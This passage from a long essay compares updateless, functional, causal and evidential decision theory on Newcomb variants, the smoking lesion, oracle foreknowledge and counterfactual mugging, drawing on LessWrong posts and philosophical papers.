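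*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two precise versions, using standard axioms for arithmetic (PA) and the stronger axioms of set theory (ZFC). ZFC can prove that whatever PA proves is true. In both versions, the agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, and so on through the smaller payoffs. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof.

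In the first version, the predictor searches for proofs in PA and has enough time to trace the agent's whole calculation. The agent searches for shorter proofs in ZFC. The agent can prove that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the agent takes one box. It therefore proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes one box.

In the second version, the axioms are swapped. The agent uses PA and can trace the predictor's whole calculation. If the predictor has filled the opaque box, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000; if not, it proves that taking both yields $1,000. Either way, it takes both. The predictor finds a short proof of this in ZFC, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

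The predictor is right in both versions, but the agent can prove only in the first version that the forecast depends on its own output. A commenter on the post suggests that two-boxing may be correct in the second, because the agent's axioms don't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still worries that the agent proves that taking one box would earn it nothing.

The same weakness can cost an agent money when it deals with people. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human, and if it finds that the human writes h, its best reply is 10 − h. A human who expects this can write 9 and leave the agent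 with 1. If the human instead expected the agent to write 5 whatever happened, each could get 5.

Drescher's problem resembles transparent Newcomb, except that the agent learns the forecast by calculating it instead of looking through the glass. Under UDT, the agent must leave out its observations when it compares policies, but it need not leave out the results of calculations, which go into the mathematical intuition it uses for the comparison.

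Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposes that the agent choose its policy early in its reasoning and use later calculations only to carry the policy out. An agent that settles on one-boxing before it simulates the predictor will take one box, and a predictor with a general understanding of the agent can foresee this. It is hard to know how early to choose, because the agent's beliefs about mathematics are chaotic after very little calculation, but if it waits too long, they include the forecast it needed to ignore. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski concludes that UDT doesn't provide the tools for coordinating several agents, and suggests that this is connected to its difficulties with logical uncertainty.

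### A forecast of the act itself

The graph of transparent Newcomb contains a loop if the predictor forecasts the act itself, because the forecast then influences the act that it is supposed to match. Which forecasts can be correct depends on the agent's policy:

| If full | If empty | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | One box |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| One box | Both boxes | Either |
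| Both boxes | One box | Neither |

The last policy makes every forecast wrong, but the third, which UDT recommends, makes every forecast right. A predictor that fills the box is right, and so is one that leaves it empty, because the agent then takes both boxes. Either forecast is consistent with the story, so the policy has no definite value.

One solution, which MacDermott and colleagues attribute to the philosopher C. J. G. Meacham, is to forbid policies that would falsify the forecast. Their own solution is to have the predictor forecast the agent's rule, meaning what the agent would do on seeing a full box. For the third policy that forecast is "one box", so the predictor fills the box. For the fourth it is "both boxes", so the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent takes one box and gets nothing. The forecast is still correct, because it was about what the agent would have done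 with a full box. This removes the loop and allows the chance of a mistake to be 1% under every policy, so the predictor's error is again independent of the agent's choice.

### Redrawing the graph with physical arrows

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached a similar graph within causal decision theory, without using logical arrows. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976 but came to see the usual excuse, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, as self-pitying. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) distinguishes an act from the decision that causes it. The decision is the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. A "reflexive" decision graph has separate nodes for the act and the decision.

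Spohn introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scanner finds at midnight that you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours, and the reward doesn't depend on whether you drink it. If you put off the decision until noon, you have no reason to drink, and knowing this makes it hard to form the intention. But suppose you decide before midnight, and deciding includes refusing to reconsider. Your decision then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and the $10,000 easily outweighs a few hours of feeling awful.

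In Newcomb's problem, Eells's extension of the tickle defence assumed that some unknown factor influenced both the decision and the forecast. Spohn proposes that the decision itself is the common cause of the forecast and the act, so the rational decision is to take one box. Every arrow in this graph represents ordinary causation.

Spohn then converts this graph back into one that contains only acts and events. One removes the decision node and draws an arrow from the act to everything else the decision caused, including earlier events. This adds an arrow from the act to the forecast. Spohn takes this arrow to represent a common cause that the smaller graph leaves out, although it looks like backward causation. Not every common cause produces such an arrow. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, a smoker may as well smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer, it is better not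 to have the desire, and so not to smoke.

Spohn concedes that people in Newcomb's problem seem to decide while standing in front of the boxes, which is too late to influence the forecast. He replies that a rational person may have been committed to one-boxing all along and merely discovers this by deliberating, much as you believed there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked. This is plausible for someone with settled habits of thought, but harder to accept for someone who wavers. And if the commitment was already in place, it isn't obvious what the deliberation decides. Dai avoids this difficulty by having the agent choose the output of a computation, which can be the same one the predictor ran earlier. This approach then needs an account of logical consequences.

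MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between Spohn's theory and updateful FDT, in which an arrow runs from the act back to the rule. But Spohn's arrows require the decision to physically cause something besides the act. A causal theorist who redraws the graph in this way takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In the twin dilemma, neither twin's decision causes the other's, so it seems she would still defect against her twin.

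## Problems in which the algorithm itself is correlated with the world

The LessWrong commenter who called UDT a patch suggested looking for a counterexample among problems in which the algorithm itself is correlated with the world. A gene that shapes how people decide would create such a correlation. So could a predictor who rewards people for running a certain algorithm, or an oracle who has already seen what the agent's choice leads to.

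### A gene that influences the rule

Suppose that, in the smoking lesion problem, 20% of people carry the gene that causes both smoking and disease, and that 90% of carriers smoke, compared with 10% of other people. Smoking itself is harmless and worth 10. All carriers and nobody else get the disease, which is worth −100.

To make this a test of UDT, let the gene act on the decision rule, so that 90% of carriers have a rule of smoking and 10% of other people do. One arrow then runs from the gene to the rule, and another from the gene to the disease. Smokers make up 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of the population. A smoker carries the gene with probability 0.18/0.26 ≈ 0.692, and someone who abstains carries it with probability 0.02/0.74 ≈ 0.027. The two ways of valuing a rule now disagree:

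| | Rule of smoking | Rule of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the rule | 10 − 100 × 0.692 ≈ −59.2 | −100 × 0.027 ≈ −2.7 |
| Intervening on the rule | 10 − 100 × 0.2 = −10 | −100 × 0.2 = −20 |

Conditioning on the rule favours abstaining, while intervening on it favours smoking. EDT gets the same figures by conditioning on the act, and CDT by intervening on the act, so adding a node for the rule changes neither result. In Newcomb's problem the two calculations agreed because no arrow led into the rule. Here an arrow leads from the gene to the rule, and the two are independent only after the agent cuts that arrow, as CDT cuts the arrow into the act.

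Theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem therefore differ on whether to smoke. MacDermott and colleagues describe an updateless version of EDT that conditions on the rule, so it recommends abstaining. FDT recommends smoking because, as *Smoking lesion* explains, the decision procedure does not influence who gets cancer, and smoking is preferable with or without cancer.

The frequencies alone don't determine whether to make the cut. Suppose there is no gene, and someone examines each person's rule and infects 69.2% of those whose rule is to smoke and 2.7% of the rest. The table of rules and diseases would be the same, but the arrow would now run from the rule to the disease. Intervening on the rule would then also give −59.2 for smoking and −2.7 for abstaining, so everyone should abstain. An agent that wants to smoke in the gene case and abstain in this one has to know which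 way the arrow points.

### The tickle defence

The tickle defence lets an evidential agent smoke without cutting any arrows in the causal graph, as long as the gene works through something the agent can notice, such as a craving. Suppose that 17 in 18 carriers and 1 in 18 non-carriers have the craving, and that 95% of people with the craving smoke, compared with 5% of people without it. These figures reproduce the smoking rates of 90% for carriers and 10% for non-carriers. Someone who notices the craving should think it 81% likely that they carry the gene. Since the gene affects smoking only through the craving, smoking doesn't change this probability. Smoking is then worth 10 − 81 = −71 and abstaining −81, so an EDT agent smokes.

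The tickle defence works only if the agent notices everything through which the gene affects their choice. Someone may know that they want a cigarette without knowing whether they want it as badly as carriers do. Eells tried to address poor introspection by using a tentative decision as the tickle. The agent decides provisionally, treats that decision as evidence and then decides again. Yudkowsky (2010) objects in *Timeless Decision Theory* that this process is not guaranteed to end. Some correlations also remain under perfect introspection. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes a Newcomb predictor who considers both the player's inclination and whether the player will follow through on it. The player's act is therefore still correlated with the prediction after the player has noticed the inclination.

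What UDT recommends depends on where the gene does its work.

If the gene produces a craving, the craving is part of the algorithm's input. Everyone with the craving can run the same algorithm S, and the gene is unconnected to what S returns. Carriers make up 20% of the population whether the policy is to smoke or abstain in response to the craving. About 23% of people have the craving, so the policy of smoking is worth 0.23 × 10 = 2.3 more than abstaining. Conditioning and intervening again give the same answer, and UDT smokes without first updating on the craving.

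This raises the question of where the smoking statistics came from, since everyone with the craving would smoke in a population that ran S. Yudkowsky asks the same question about a version of the problem in which chewing gum protects against throat abscesses. Among carriers of a certain gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses and 99% of those who don't. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. If everyone were a causal theorist, everyone would start chewing as soon as the study came out, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. The correlation can last only if people with and without the gene decide differently.

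Yudkowsky therefore supposes that the gene selects which algorithm a person runs. Non-carriers run an evidential algorithm, E, which avoids gum because chewing it would be bad news. Carriers run X, which chews. The gene can't change what X returns, any more than it can change the product of two numbers, so the graph has an arrow from the gene to the act but none from the gene to the output of X. If X returned "avoid gum", every carrier would avoid it. Avoiding gum would then no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and more carriers would die. X is therefore right to chew, and the redrawn graph gives this answer without cutting an arrow.

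Conditioning on "my algorithm returns 'chew'" works as long as the agent knows that it is running X. If it might be running E, that statement is evidence that its algorithm is X, and so that it carries the gene, whereas "X returns 'chew'" isn't. Dai's suggestion is to condition on what a particular piece of source code outputs, as in "X returns 'chew'", which gives it an advantage over conditioning on "I chew".

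This still leaves a gap when the agent knows its own code but not the code that carriers run. In the smoking example, the agent might have heard only that carriers mostly smoke. If it supposes that its own code returns "smoke", it has some reason to think that carriers run the same code. With the frequencies above, conditioning again gives −59.2 and −2.7. Intervening on the output still gives −10 and −20, but the output is a mathematical fact, and there is no settled account of how to intervene on one.

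The gene might also interfere with carrying out a decision. According to a comment under *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, a lesion that affects the ability to reason makes the question ill defined, because some strategies may be impossible for the agent. Specifying how often the agent is in control makes it well defined. Suppose that 80% of people smoke if they carry the gene and don't if they lack it, whatever they decide. The remaining 20% act on their decisions, and half of them have so far decided to smoke. This also produces smoking rates of 90% among carriers and 10% among others. If the agent doesn't know which group it is in, a policy of smoking is worth −16.4 and a policy of abstaining −18.4. Smoking is still better, but by only 2, because the decision usually doesn't affect whether the agent smokes.

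Redrawing the graph solves the problem when the gene acts on desires, on self-control or on which known algorithm a person runs. It doesn't help an agent for whom the output of its own algorithm is evidence about the gene. That agent still has to decide whether to cut the arrow, which is the old dispute between EDT and CDT applied to algorithms instead of actions.

### Payoffs that depend on which algorithm one runs

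Causal decision theorists such as Gibbard and Harper say that they end up poorer than one-boxers because Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. They can add that it is just as easy to invent a predictor who punishes people for following the theory one-boxers favour.

Yudkowsky describes a predictor that inspects an agent called Quenya at 7 a.m. It leaves the opaque box empty if she follows decision theory Q and puts in $1,000,000 if she follows any other theory, regardless of what she will do with the boxes.

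Now let Q be UDT. The UDT agent works out that the box's contents are the same whatever its algorithm returns, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A causal agent also takes both boxes but gets $1,001,000. The UDT agent gets a million dollars less because the box's contents are strongly linked to which algorithm the agent runs. The contents are still independent of the algorithm's output in every sense, so the UDT agent's calculation is correct.

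Redrawing the graph can't help this agent, because none of its outputs would make it a different kind of agent. A redrawn graph could help a programmer who is deciding which algorithm to install. The programmer would treat the installation as the choice and avoid UDT. A UDT agent that heard about the scheme at 6 a.m. could also rewrite itself in time, since it would then have that option.

For any decision theory, a predictor could penalize agents for using it, whatever they decide, so comparing theories by their results requires leaving some problems out. Yudkowsky limits the comparison to problems he calls decision-determined, in which the agent affects the outcome only through what it decides, or would decide, when it faces the choice. Two agents who make the same decision therefore have the same prospects, however they reach it.

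The condition applies to how the problem works, and a record of past results isn't enough to establish it. Suppose that everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. It could still be that everyone who took B had a genotype that reacts badly to it, and that people with the other genotype would be ill for only a day. Someone who knows that they have the other genotype should then take B.

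Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem doesn't quite qualify. In a footnote, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees that the player will decide by tossing a coin, so two players who both take one box can have different prospects. Adding "toss a coin" as a third option easily fixes this. The same fix works for any feature of the agent's reasoning that the agent can choose, but the agent can't choose whether to be a UDT agent.

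Causal theorists can propose a narrower class of problems, in which payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. No agent outperforms a causal one on those problems, but the class excludes Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky's class covers only decisions the agent faces at some point, so it leaves out counterfactual mugging. UDT needs the wider class Arbital assigns it, in which payoffs may depend on the agent's whole policy.

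Each theory is therefore bound to do best in the class of problems defined for it. If a payoff depends on an agent only through some variable, whether the act, the decision or the policy, then an agent that knows this and picks the best value of that variable can't do worse than any other agent. Doing best in that class doesn't show that the variable was the right one to choose.

Yudkowsky has two better arguments for a wide class of problems. First, any problem in which payoffs depend only on acts is also decision-determined, so an agent built for the wider class does as well there as a causal agent does. Second, other people have ordinary reasons to respond to what someone is going to decide. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker would spend $20 on food and petrol to bring the hitchhiker home and wants $100 in return. She has no opinion about rationality and only wants to know whether he will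 pay. If his face reveals this even slightly, his payoff depends partly on what he would decide in the city.

The second argument supports including such problems within the boundary, but doesn't justify excluding all others. Yudkowsky concedes that the real hitchhiker's problem isn't strictly decision-determined, since how people reason may affect how readily they blush. Someone can also care about another agent's algorithm without malice. If it is easier to find out which program a trading partner runs than to work out what the program will do, a purely selfish trader might deal only with certain programs. UDT could lose money to such a trader for reasons unrelated to its outputs.

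The causal theorist can object more directly that a person's future decision is as fixed a fact about them as their genotype. In a dialogue by James Joyce that Yudkowsky quotes, Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, admits that she wishes she were the type of person who refuses it, like Irene. She says she is wishing for Irene's options, and that this doesn't commit her to approving of Irene's choice. For Rachel, Newcomb's predictor and Quenya's predictor both pay people according to their type. Yudkowsky sees a difference because Irene's type is just her decision, which Rachel could have made too.

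Some restriction is unavoidable, and everyone can accept leaving out Quenya's predictor. But including Newcomb's predictor assumes that a decision is still up to the agent after someone has predicted it. The comparison also assumes that a rational pattern of behaviour is one that benefits the agent. Two-boxers deny both assumptions, and *On Functional Decision Theory* identifies the second as the basis of the case for FDT.

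### Evidence from the future

Cutting the arrows into a choice is supposed to make the choice independent of everything it doesn't affect. The philosophers Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that an evidential agent can therefore get the recommendations of causal decision theory by conditioning on an intervention instead of an ordinary act. They relied on the causal Markov condition, an axiom of causal graphs which implies that two variables are independent unless one influences the other, they have a common cause, or we have conditioned on a common effect of both.

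Stern points out that the last exception matters if an agent has "exotic evidence", meaning evidence about the effects of its own choice. In the Birthweight Problem, you are pregnant, and an oracle tells you that your baby will be born underweight. Underweight babies do better on average if their mothers smoked, because otherwise the cause is probably a genetic condition, which is worse. You would find smoking slightly unpleasant, and you must decide whether to start.

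Suppose that 5% of babies have the condition and that all of them are underweight. Of the others, 40% are underweight if the mother smokes and 5% if she doesn't. Once you know that the baby will be underweight, the probability of the condition is

- if you smoke: 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 12%
- if you don't: 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 51%.

These figures stay the same even if your choice is an intervention with no causes. The correlation runs through the birthweight, which is an effect of the choice, so removing the causal arrows into the choice doesn't remove the correlation. Similarly, once you know the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. An evidential agent who is worried enough about the condition takes up smoking, even though smoking can't change the baby's genes.

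Choosing a rule by intervention wouldn't help an agent who has updated on the oracle's report, because the rule also affects the birthweight. If the agent leaves the report out of the calculation and uses the prior, the condition has a probability of 5% whether the policy is always to smoke or never to smoke, and never smoking is better. UDT's answer here comes from not updating, rather than from the extra node or the cut arrow.

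Interventions can fail to be independent even without an oracle. In another of Stern's examples, one meteorologist thinks there is an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai, while a second thinks both chances are 40%. Both treat the two events as independent, and you know that one of them is right but have no idea which. You should start out 60% confident of bad air in Shanghai. If you see rain in New Orleans, your confidence should rise to 0.4/0.6 ≈ 67%, because the rain is evidence that the first meteorologist is right. In the same way, your choice could be evidence about how likely you were to make it, and so about anything else on which your theories of the world differ.

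To rescue Meek and Glymour's idea, Stern proposes that a choice is genuine only if each option has the same objective chance beforehand. You then learn nothing about the chances by choosing, because every theory you take seriously assigns the same ones. An oracle's report can make the chances unequal, and then you no longer have a genuine choice and the rules of rational choice don't apply. This is a serious drawback, since almost everyone comes to a decision already inclined one way. Stern doesn't insist on the proposal, and says that if it is false, that may be the start of an argument against causal recommendations.

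### Whether foreknowledge is a new problem

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that evidence of this kind raises no new problem for CDT. On this view, some of the supposed counterexamples rest on mistakes about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose someone offers you a bet on a fair coin that costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, and an oracle tells you the coin will land tails. A causal theorist who uses the 50% chance of heads values the bet at $25 and takes it, which is a bad choice given what the oracle said. Gallow replies that your bet doesn't influence the coin, so you should hold the result fixed when you imagine betting, in which case betting loses $50.

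UDT handles this case well. Assuming the oracle would also have announced heads, a policy of betting only after hearing "heads" is worth 0.5 × $100 = $50, compared with $25 for always betting. An updateless agent can use foreknowledge like any other observation, as long as it concerns something the agent doesn't affect.

In other cases, Gallow thinks CDT's advice is strange but correct. Suppose Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. You have a sticker to put on either gift, and an oracle tells you that whichever gift you choose will turn out to contain the toy. Gallow says it makes no difference which one you choose, because a sticker can't change what Santa packed, even though it is tempting to choose your own.

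Gallow compares this with a choice between two boxes that always have the same contents. Both hold $100 if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take the left one, and both hold $10 otherwise. An EDT agent would pay up to $90 to take the left box. A CDT agent is indifferent, since switching boxes never changes the amount. Gallow says a causal theorist who accepts this verdict should also accept the one about the sticker, because in both cases you control only your evidence about a fact and not the fact itself.

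The comparison works for CDT but not for UDT. If the predictor studied the agent's rule, a rule of taking the left box is worth $100 and a rule of taking the right box is worth $10, so UDT takes the left. But Santa didn't study anyone's rule. Under the prior, you have a 50% chance of getting the toy whether your policy is always to put the sticker on your own gift or always to put it on your sister's. So even if foreknowledge only repeats old problems for CDT, it introduces a correlation for UDT that doesn't come from prediction.

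The theories also disagree about the Pauper's Problem. A pauper has to fight tomorrow and can spend his life savings on armour. He has a 90% chance of surviving with it and 10% without it. An oracle tells him that he will survive. Surviving is worth 10, and keeping his savings is worth an extra 1 whether he lives or dies. If c is his probability for buying the armour, the values are:

| | Buy | Don't buy |
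|---|---|---|
| EDT, after the report | 10 | 11 |
| CDT, after the report | 9 + c | 11 − 9c |
| UDT, comparing policies that ignore the report | 9 | 2 |

An evidential agent doesn't buy the armour, because the report makes survival certain either way. For a causal agent, whichever act he expects to perform looks better, because the armour probably saves his life if he is going to buy it and is unnecessary if he isn't. His preference switches at c = 0.2. Gallow regards this kind of instability as a real defect in CDT, but one it already had in cases with predictors, such as Death in Damascus. The UDT agent buys the armour.

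Gallow and Stern disagree about one of Stern's earlier cases, in which smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Stern's theory recommended smoking, on the grounds that your lungs will blacken anyway. Gallow replies that you don't know that they would blacken *whatever* you did. If nothing but smoking blackens lungs, someone who hears the prophecy, smokes and dies was killed by smoking. Deciding not to smoke should make you doubt the prophecy. Stern answers that if you are certain the oracle foresaw your own choice, you have no genuine choice, so the question of what you should do doesn't arise. Gallow's answer seems better, because someone who has just heard the prophecy can still choose not to smoke.

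The remaining difficulty for UDT is a loop in which the oracle's report can influence the act, the act influences the event, and the event causes the report. The sticker policies so far have ignored the report. Suppose instead that your policy is to put the sticker on your own gift if the oracle announces "toy" and on your sister's if it announces "coal". Either announcement then comes true if Santa gave you the toy and turns out false if he gave you the coal. An agent that rules out false prophecies should conclude that this policy guarantees it the toy, even though nobody predicted anything and Santa had already finished packing. An agent that allows the oracle to make mistakes gives this policy the same 50% chance of getting the toy as any other.

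In transparent Newcomb, MacDermott and colleagues removed a similar loop by having the predictor forecast the agent's rule instead of its act. That doesn't work here, because an oracle reports an event that the act has helped to bring about, rather than forecasting from the rule. A causal graph can't contain the loop, so UDT would have to use its "mathematical intuition" to determine which histories are possible under each policy.

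## Whether to choose by the prior after the evidence is in

In transparent Newcomb and the Birthweight Problem, UDT reaches its answer by ignoring something the agent has learned, so it can recommend an action that is worse given what the agent now knows. This drawback is easiest to see in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that pays Omega $100 after heads gets nothing in return.

### The case for paying and the case against

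Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) rules out the easy justifications for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it can't have promised anything beforehand, and Omega will never come back. The agent can't appeal to gains in parallel worlds either, because the coin landed the same way in nearly all of them. Paying now looks "absurd", yet before the toss it was worth $4,950 more in expectation than refusing. Nesov left readers to decide whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning.

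The main argument for paying is that an agent shouldn't work against itself. Before the toss, an agent that updates wants its later self to pay on heads, and would even sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it later refused. After heads, it wants to keep the money. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* compares this kind of dynamic inconsistency with how people discount the future. Someone may prefer $150 in 53 weeks to $100 in 52 weeks, but take the $100 when it is due rather than wait another week. The comparison is imperfect because the agent has learned how the coin landed, while the impatient person has learned nothing new, and people usually should change their plans when they learn something relevant.

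One reader answered Nesov by imagining the other outcome. Suppose Omega says that the coin landed tails and that it would have given you $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that you would refuse to pay on heads. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, which means paying when heads comes up. Another reader objected that wanting to be that sort of person made sense while both outcomes were possible, but that paying after the coin has landed heads can't win anything.

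A third reader retold the story without a predictor. A lottery has two tickets left, at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would pay Bob back. But Bob is a friend, and you want him to do you more favours, whereas Omega is a stranger who will never return. Bob's ticket also had the same chance of winning whether or not you would have repaid him, so the story leaves out the link between your willingness to pay and your chance of winning, which is what makes Nesov's problem hard.

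The case for paying is stronger in a symmetric version of the game. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other side. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 either way, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. An agent that never takes its counterfactual selves into account is therefore certain to do worse here. In Nesov's game, however, an agent that sees heads loses $100 by paying. The symmetric game is also a twin dilemma in which the twins are on opposite sides of the coin. An evidential agent may therefore pay even if it updates on the coin, since paying after heads is evidence that it would have paid after tails.

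### The best policy and the rational act

Given the story, nobody disputes that paying is the best policy in advance, but it doesn't follow that the agent acts rationally when it pays. As *On Functional Decision Theory* points out, decision theorists have long accepted that it can be better to be irrational. For example, people known to be stubborn are less likely to be blackmailed, but on the standard view it is still irrational for them to refuse when paying would leave them better off.

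This suggests that the theories can be reconciled by using UDT to judge which policy is best and CDT and EDT to judge which act is best. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum takes a similar approach, treating UDT and its relatives as a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that it is worth committing in advance to refuse blackmail, if one can. Since nobody can foresee every such case, the essay proposes a single general commitment, made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who keeps this commitment acts as FDT recommends, but needn't believe that they control the past or that the act itself is rational.

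The essay tests this on a version of Bomb, a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill. You must take either the left or the right box. If you take the right box, you will spend a few hours cleaning up glitter. The left box is transparent, and you can see that it contains a bomb, which will burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor who errs once in 10²⁴ cases put the bomb there because it forecast that you would take the right box on seeing one. Otherwise, the predictor would have put nothing in the left box, and you could have taken it without harm. In advance, a policy of taking the right box on seeing a bomb makes the cleaning almost certain, while a policy of taking the left box carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death. The second policy is better unless burning to death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. FDT therefore recommends taking the left box even though you can see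 the bomb.

Many critics think this refutes FDT. If the choice means keeping a commitment made by one's past self, one can at least imagine a person making it. But the commitment reading doesn't explain why someone who can see the bomb ought to keep the commitment if they are able to break it. The essay favours a different defence of FDT and argues that the commitment reading ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it tries to set aside.

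A recent defence of UDT on LessWrong rejects the truce. It takes the perspective of a designer, who judges a whole decision procedure by how well it does on average in a situation. The procedure may run several times in one situation, as when Omega uses it to work out what the agent would do on heads. In counterfactual mugging, procedures that pay do better on average than procedures that refuse.

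A fair test should also give the agent accurate beliefs, which can be understood in two ways. On the first reading, Omega may imagine an agent that sees heads when the coin landed tails, and UDT does best. On the second, even imagined agents must have accurate beliefs, so an agent that sees heads must allow that it may exist only in Omega's imagination, and it may then choose to pay without giving up updating. The essay leans towards the first reading because it covers more problems. A causal theorist can reject the whole approach by denying that average success makes an act rational, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem.

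The essay's other argument is that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, like an animal's organs, so good advice shouldn't set one decision against another. This still allows some updating. Suppose the agent cares only about whichever world is real. When it sees how the coin landed, it learns which world that is, and the self that sees heads has no reason to make sacrifices for the self that would have seen tails. Whether the agent should pay therefore depends partly on what it values, as Sleeping Beauty's bets do in Armstrong's analysis.

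Dai has raised a related worry. UDT assigns utilities to whole execution histories, so it can't represent special concern for *this* person, here and now, which human beings seem to have. Dai isn't sure whether a human should pay Omega, but is more confident that people should build AIs that would.

### Reasons for someone who has promised nothing

Going updateless means, roughly, doing things that look bad by one's present lights. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) asks what could persuade someone who isn't already updateless to do this. Three of its four answers start from views the person may already hold, and they don't cover the same cases:

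| Reason to pay | If one had made no commitment before Omega asked | If Omega uses a digit of π as its coin |
|---|---|---|
| One committed earlier to following the best policies | No reason to pay | Can justify paying if the digit was unknown when one committed |
| One cares about the other world | Can justify paying | Hard to justify, since no possible world has a different digit |
| One may be Omega's simulation | Can justify paying | Unclear |

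The cases a commitment covers also depend on which decision theory the agent followed when making it. Suppose Omega made its prediction before the agent committed. An agent that followed causal decision theory at that point has no reason to pay, because the commitment can't have influenced the prediction, but one that followed evidential decision theory may pay, because having committed is evidence about what Omega predicted.

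The third reason works only if Omega misleads its simulation about the coin, although the story says that Omega is honest. Omega might also simulate an agent with different goals. It could run the same algorithm with a desire for staplers to find out whether a paperclip maker would pay. A causal agent that suspects it is this copy has no reason to win money for making paperclips.

The fourth answer is to adopt UDT because the alternatives are worse. *Disentangling four motivations* calls this the most persuasive answer, mainly because theories that update need probabilities for where or when an agent is, and these can lead the agent to accept bets that are sure to lose. This is a good reason to prefer UDT for the absent-minded driver but a weaker reason to pay Omega, because "the coin landed heads" is an ordinary fact about the world, and an agent can update on it without asking which copy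 it is.

### Where the weights come from

All the calculations in favour of paying give each side of the coin a weight of 0.5. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where this number comes from. For a reader who has just heard the problem, it is the ordinary probability of a fair coin. The agent knows that the coin landed heads, so 0.5 is a probability it used to have, or would have had. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) says that the two worlds have equal weight "by assumption", and that learning the result doesn't change this.

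The assumption includes an unstated choice about how much the agent should ignore. The agent is supposed to ignore the coin's result but take Omega's honesty and the terms of the game for granted, even though it learned all of this in one conversation. A reader of Nesov's post illustrated this by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the probability of meeting Omega. Paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. A UDT agent still uses p after it meets Omega, even though it then knows that it hasn't met No-mega.

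The usual answer is that No-mega deserves very little weight, or that an equally far-fetched being who rewards payers would cancel it out. This is sensible, but the recommendation to pay then depends on a judgement about how likely various predictors were before the agent met any of them.

UDT maximises a weighted sum, just as ordinary decision theory does, and its weights can be read as degrees of caring about different worlds. The agent is supposed to settle these weights before it chooses. In the LessWrong thread where a commenter called UDT a patch, someone asked whether the weights could turn out to depend on the agent's plan. The absent-minded driver's probability of being at the first exit had also seemed possible to settle in advance, but it depends on the plan. The person who replied thought that the known difficulties come from an agent knowing too much about its own output, which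 concerns its beliefs about mathematics and not the weights.

In Dai's original theory, the agent's output doesn't change the weights of the world-programs, which are part of the agent's specification. These weights apply to whole worlds, not to visits to exits, so they don't vary with the plan as the driver's probability does. But if the agent can change what it cares about, the weights could depend on its choice. One would then have to say that the agent should judge such a change by its original preferences, and it isn't obvious why those should take priority.

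Trying to make them fairer can also make them depend on the decision problem. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case in which Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100, always based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that the agent would pay. A UDT agent pays every week forever, because the calculation never changes. Demski suspects that many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

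Demski's tentative alternative is to treat the two worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose that Omega will come five times, that the agent has $500, and that a fair bargain maximises the product of the agent's final wealth in the two worlds. Agreeing twice gives $20,500 in one world and $300 in the other, a product of 6,150,000. Agreeing three times gives 6,100,000, and agreeing every time gives zero, because the agent has no money left after heads. So the agent should agree twice and then refuse.

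An agent that weights heads and tails equally would not choose to pay only sometimes. Paying sometimes would be as good as paying always only if tails had a weight of 1/101, at which each payment breaks even. That weight depends on the sums of money involved, so the agent couldn't set it before knowing what Omega was offering, and it wouldn't represent the probability of tails. Demski admits that the bargaining idea is only a sketch. In a single counterfactual mugging, the agent in the world where the coin lands heads gains nothing from the deal and has no reason to agree to it.

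### When the prior is poor

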